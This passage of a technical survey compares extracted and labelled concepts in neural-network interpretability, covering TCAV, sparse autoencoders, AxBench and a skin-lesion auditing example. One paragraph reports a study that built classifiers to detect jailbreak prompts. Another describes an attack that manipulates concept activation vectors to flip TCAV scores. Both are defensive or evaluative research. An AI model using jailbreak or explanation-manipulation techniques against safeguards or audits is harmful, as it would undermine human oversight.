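One of PCBM-ReD's published explanations has a similar mismatch. For a photograph of a bassoon, the top three concepts were "a long-handled tool", "a cylindrical tube with a shiny finish" and "a polished gold or silver musical instrument", but bassoons are usually wooden. The third concept may represent wind instruments in general, in which case the classifier is using sensible information that has been given the wrong name.

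Removing shortcuts from the vocabulary can make more concept names wrong. For example, HU-MCD extracted human hands as a concept for the class "tailed frog". PCBM-ReD's rating step would probably reject "human hands", but CLIP's activations would still contain the information. Suppose hands have the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the only available name is "smooth skin", with the direction (1, 0). A photograph with five units of hands has the activation (3, 4). The best reconstruction is three units of "smooth skin", even if no frog is visible, and the remainder, (0, 4), is discarded. The classifier still uses part of the hands shortcut, but the explanation looks free of shortcuts because it lists only "smooth skin".

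Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations on whether the concepts were visible features, described the image faithfully, and had a causal relationship to the prediction. PCBM-ReD scored higher than concept names written without access to the images, and higher than a version of the method without the rating step. Volunteers could judge the first two criteria by looking at the photograph, but for the third they could judge only whether the concept was a plausible reason for the prediction, because they did not see what happened to the prediction when the concept changed.

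General models have more trouble naming concepts in specialised subjects. On skin lesions, PCBM-ReD was 1.8 points less accurate than the linear classifier, and Gong and colleagues suspect that general vision-language models can't describe lesions in the proper terms. The top three concepts for two of the four diagnoses they illustrate included "mix of brown, black, gray colors", which is much less specific than the clinical terms in *SkinCon*.

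## Extracted and pre-established concepts compared

An analyst knows what a pre-established concept means before testing whether a network uses it, but has to interpret an extracted concept after finding it. For example, an analyst with the clinical terms from *SkinCon* can test whether a classifier relies on erosion. Extracting concepts from the same classifier may instead produce a group of photographs with brownish patches, and the analyst then has to work out what the group means.

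### What each kind can discover

A test of pre-established concepts scores only the concepts on its list. ACE and HU-MCD had no list, so they could extract the basketball jerseys and the hands holding tailed frogs, which few people would have thought to collect examples of.

But other methods can also find surprises. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first seemed promising for identifying faulty datasets and spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but not in general. They then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. In a post about the work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that the SAEs' advantage disappeared in several settings once they had found a strong method for comparison.

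Extraction can also miss most of the concepts present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The network may still use a concept that is missing from an extracted set.

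### Why data alone cannot single out the meaningful concepts

This problem has a theoretical side. Suppose every photograph in a dataset shows a ball, and only its size $z_1$ and its brightness $z_2$ vary. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define two mixtures of them:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The mixtures are also independent and normally distributed, and determine the photograph just as completely. For example, a ball with size 1 and brightness 1 has mixtures of 1.41 and 0. The photographs alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing size and brightness over the two mixtures.

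*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that for any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets in which every new factor depends on all the original ones, yet the data have exactly the same distribution. An algorithm can therefore only single out the meaningful factors with further assumptions. NMF assumes that concept amounts are never negative, and an SAE assumes that only a few concepts are active at once. These assumptions narrow the choice, but they may not match how people categorize the world.

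A trained classifier adds information because its output depends on some differences between inputs and not on others. If the score for "moon" is $2z_1$, it depends only on size. In terms of the mixtures, the same score is $\sqrt{2}\,u_1 + \sqrt{2}\,u_2$. The first formula needs only one concept, so a preference for short explanations favors size. But if the score is $z_1 + z_2$, it equals $\sqrt{2}\,u_1$, and the same preference favors the mixture $u_1$. A reader might then get one concept that means "large and bright" instead of two familiar ones, because the classifier's output doesn't show which differences people have words for.

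### How labelled examples define a concept

Labels give concepts familiar names. Sinha and Zhang (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that human labels also give people more control over a self-explaining model's concepts and more trust in them. But a model that reports a named concept may not be detecting it. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which concept bottleneck models still reported certain concepts after researchers had covered the part of the image that showed them.

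In a post-hoc test, the meaning of "dog" also depends on which photographs of dogs the analyst uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained a single network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. One of their methods fits a weight to each labelled concept so that the weighted sum predicts the network's output. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three scenes:

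| Scene | Concepts with ADE20K | Concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The network is the same in both columns, so the differences come from the photographs and their labels. Other methods' results also changed with the dataset. Network Dissection, which names neurons after the labelled concepts they respond to, gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

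Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts on each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. The researchers suspect the CAVs differ because the collections contain different mixes of photographs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections with concept labels exist.

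### Whether results repeat

A CAV also depends on the random examples the analyst contrasts with the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models are consistent with this result.

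In most of the experiments, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling or hardly fell at all as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, because the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose that with unlimited random examples, 60 of 100 zebra photographs would have a clearly positive sensitivity, 30 a clearly negative one, and 10 a sensitivity of exactly zero. With a finite number of examples, a small error in the CAV makes those ten sensitivities positive or negative. More examples make the error smaller, but the signs still depend on chance. If all ten change sign together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.7 from run to run.

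Averaging over runs solves this problem. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.05 for one run and 0.05 / √25 = 0.01 for the average of 25 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random examples for a stable TCAV score. For a stable CAV, they recommend using as many random examples as possible and a simpler calculation that subtracts the mean activation of the random examples from that of the concept's examples.

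Averaging over repeated draws of counter-examples does not help if their source is poorly chosen. Suppose the striped examples have a mean activation of (3, 2). Counter-examples with a mean of (1, 2) give the CAV (2, 0), while counter-examples with a mean of (3, 0) give (0, 2). If the gradient for a photograph is (0.5, −0.5), the sensitivity is 1 with the first CAV and −1 with the second. Repeated draws from either source would keep producing a sensitivity with the same sign.

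Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of counter-examples "rather arbitrary" and demonstrate a worst case. Their attack searches for a CAV that gives the sensitivities of chosen classes the wrong sign, which pushes the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. They used it to shift the sensitivities for three classes in a classifier of small images. The attack operates directly on activations, so it doesn't show that someone could do the same by picking ordinary photographs. But a company that audits its own model has an interest in the result, so it should have to finalize and publish its counter-examples before computing any scores.

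Extracted concepts can be unstable too, as the SAEs trained with different random seeds showed, and repeating the procedure helps there as well.

### Whether the explanation follows the model

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects these objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations. They measured accuracy with normalised average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept at the top. The normalisation makes scores for rare and common concepts comparable.

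The median was 7.6% for the concepts in the Broden collection, compared with 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. For the birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" itself scored 43.3%, but the five main concepts in its explanation scored less:

- toilet, 39.9%
- shower, 18.8%
- countertop, 12.6%
- bathtub, 11.1%
- screen door, 9.6%

The explanations for all ten scenes that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined included at least one such concept. They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, although this alone doesn't make it correct.

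A low score is a good reason for suspicion, but a linear classifier can also fail on a concept that the network represents well. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which the average activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, so "stripes" has no accurate CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the straight boundary with a curved one and call the area inside it a concept activation region. Their score for a class is the share of its examples in that region. This detects the stripes, but doesn't show that the class score depends on them.

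Unlike pre-established concepts, extracted concepts come from the model's activations, and the analyst can measure their fidelity by reconstructing the activations from them. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the model uses each concept, as the irrelevant purple nodes in the graph experiments showed. Both kinds of concept therefore need to be tested by changing the concept and checking how the predictions change.

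### Costs for annotators and readers

Labels can be expensive, as the dermatologists' 155,040 judgements show, but for everyday concepts in text they have become very cheap. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 72 training texts containing each concept, at less than $0.00006 per text, or less than half a cent per concept. The training texts without the concept came from the model under study, and all concepts shared them. In such cases, the price of labels is no longer a good reason to prefer extraction, though it remains one in subjects where a general language model lacks the right terms.

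Concept-based explanations also have drawbacks for readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to predict which of four scenes the network had chosen for a photograph. Some workers ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the interface computed a score for each scene from their answers. Others saw only ten example images per scene.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that workers found | Scene predicted correctly | Median time per image |
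|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The workers took longer when explanations had more concepts, and they were no more accurate. The advantage over example images was also small relative to the variation in individual results. When the workers chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit is based partly on preferences, and developers looking for an error may accept longer lists. But it also applies to extracted concepts, and the tabular model XNNTab exceeds it on one dataset, where a typical prediction has about 115 active entries.

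### Contests between labelled probes and sparse autoencoders

Recent studies of language models compare the two approaches on the same tasks. The method that uses concept labels is usually a linear probe, which, like TCAV, trains a linear classifier on activations.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of four layers in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE entries. In the detection task, each method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept. Some texts used a related word in a different sense to make the task harder. In the steering task, most methods added the concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic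 mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE entry chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE entry chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
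| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The methods that used labels were far better at detection. But when Wu and colleagues used the labels only to choose an SAE entry, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the best method. So the SAEs often contained an entry that detected the concept, but the automatic descriptions led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues agree that poor descriptions account for at least part of the SAEs' results.

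The detection task may also have been too easy. Simple word counts reached 0.914, probably because the texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote about a concept contain telltale words. A concept such as irony, which has no typical vocabulary, would be a harder test.

Labels helped less with steering. The linear probe was almost perfect at detection but scored below the SAEs at steering, so a direction that separates examples well may have little influence on what the model writes. This matters for explanations because CAVs are usually judged by how accurately they detect a concept.

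Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the SAEs would score higher with better labels. They matched SAE entries to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum after some filtering. On several forums, these entries steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The comparison is indirect, because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also worked better with these tags. The result shows that some extracted directions influence the model's output, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled posts to find them.

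In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some kinds of jailbreak (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on new kinds. They had hoped that a classifier limited to a few SAE entries would depend less on accidental patterns, but it did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe was nearly perfect and much simpler. Partly because of this result, the group made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

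Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader comparison. Classifiers built on SAE entries sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. All the classifiers in these last two studies were trained with labels, so the studies compare raw activations with extracted concepts as inputs to a supervised classifier.

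*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions an earlier study that successfully used SAEs to find and remove a bias in a classifier, but notes that such studies examine one example each and vary in how carefully they test alternatives. The comparisons in AxBench and the DeepMind test are also one-sided, because both name the concept in advance. They are strong evidence for using labels when the analyst knows what to look for, but they don't measure whether a method can reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

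### An auditor and an engineer

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious lesion, and an auditor wants to know whether these marks raise the classifier's malignant score.

The auditor needs a pre-established concept. "Ink mark" has a clear definition, and an annotator can label a few hundred photographs in a day. Extraction might return a group that mixes ink with bruises, or no ink group at all, and neither result would settle the question. An audit has to be able to conclude that the bias is absent or small, and the lack of an ink group is poor evidence for that.

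An engineer at the same hospital wants to find out why the classifier is right 90% of the time at one clinic and 78% at another. Clinical terms such as "plaque" and "erosion" may not help, because the cause may have nothing to do with skin. The engineer can extract concepts from the photographs that the classifier classifies as malignant, including those it gets wrong. Suppose one of 20 extracted concepts seems to show rulers, which the second clinic places next to lesions to record their size. The auditor, who has labels only for ink, would have missed the rulers.

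The engineer has only a suspicion at this point, because the photographs with rulers may also show larger lesions, and the classifier may be responding to the size of the lesions.

### From an extracted concept to a labelled test

At this point, the engineer needs what the auditor had from the start, a defined concept and labelled examples. The two approaches join in four steps:

1. Extract concepts from one part of the data.
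2. Turn the interesting one into a rule that an annotator can apply, such as "a ruler is visible", and write down the expected effect on the prediction.
3. Collect and label new photographs, including ones with similar objects, such as pens.
4. Measure how the predictions change with the labelled concept, if possible by changing nothing else.

For the last step, the clinic could photograph 100 benign lesions twice, once with a ruler and once without. Suppose the classifier labels 12 of them malignant without the ruler. Adding the ruler changes 24 labels from benign to malignant and 4 from malignant to benign, so the total rises to 12 + 24 − 4 = 32. Lesion size can't explain the increase because both sets show the same lesions. The photographs with pens show whether the classifier responds to rulers in particular or to any long object.

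The test needs new photographs because the engineer picked the ruler concept after looking at the old ones. Suppose none of the 20 extracted concepts affects the predictions, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to do so by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance that at least one concept appears to affect the predictions is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If the engineer then tests just one concept on new photographs, the chance that it appears to affect the predictions there is only 5%.

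The name can also reflect a coincidence in the data. Jørgensen and Hansen point to earlier research in which the apparent meaning of a neuron changed with the dataset used to interpret it. In the first clinic's photographs, a direction might seem to respond to rulers because every long object there is a ruler. To guard against a related problem in their own study, Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their method on one layer and seven forums, and reserved a second layer and four other forums for checking it.

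The second clinic is the right source of fresh photographs because the unexplained errors occur there. Photographs from a stock-photo website would also be new, but given the results with ADE20K and Pascal, the engineer should expect them to give a different answer. If the ruler turns out to have no effect, the engineer may look through the test photographs for a better idea, such as the clinic's lighting. Those photographs then become part of the search, so testing the new idea requires another set.
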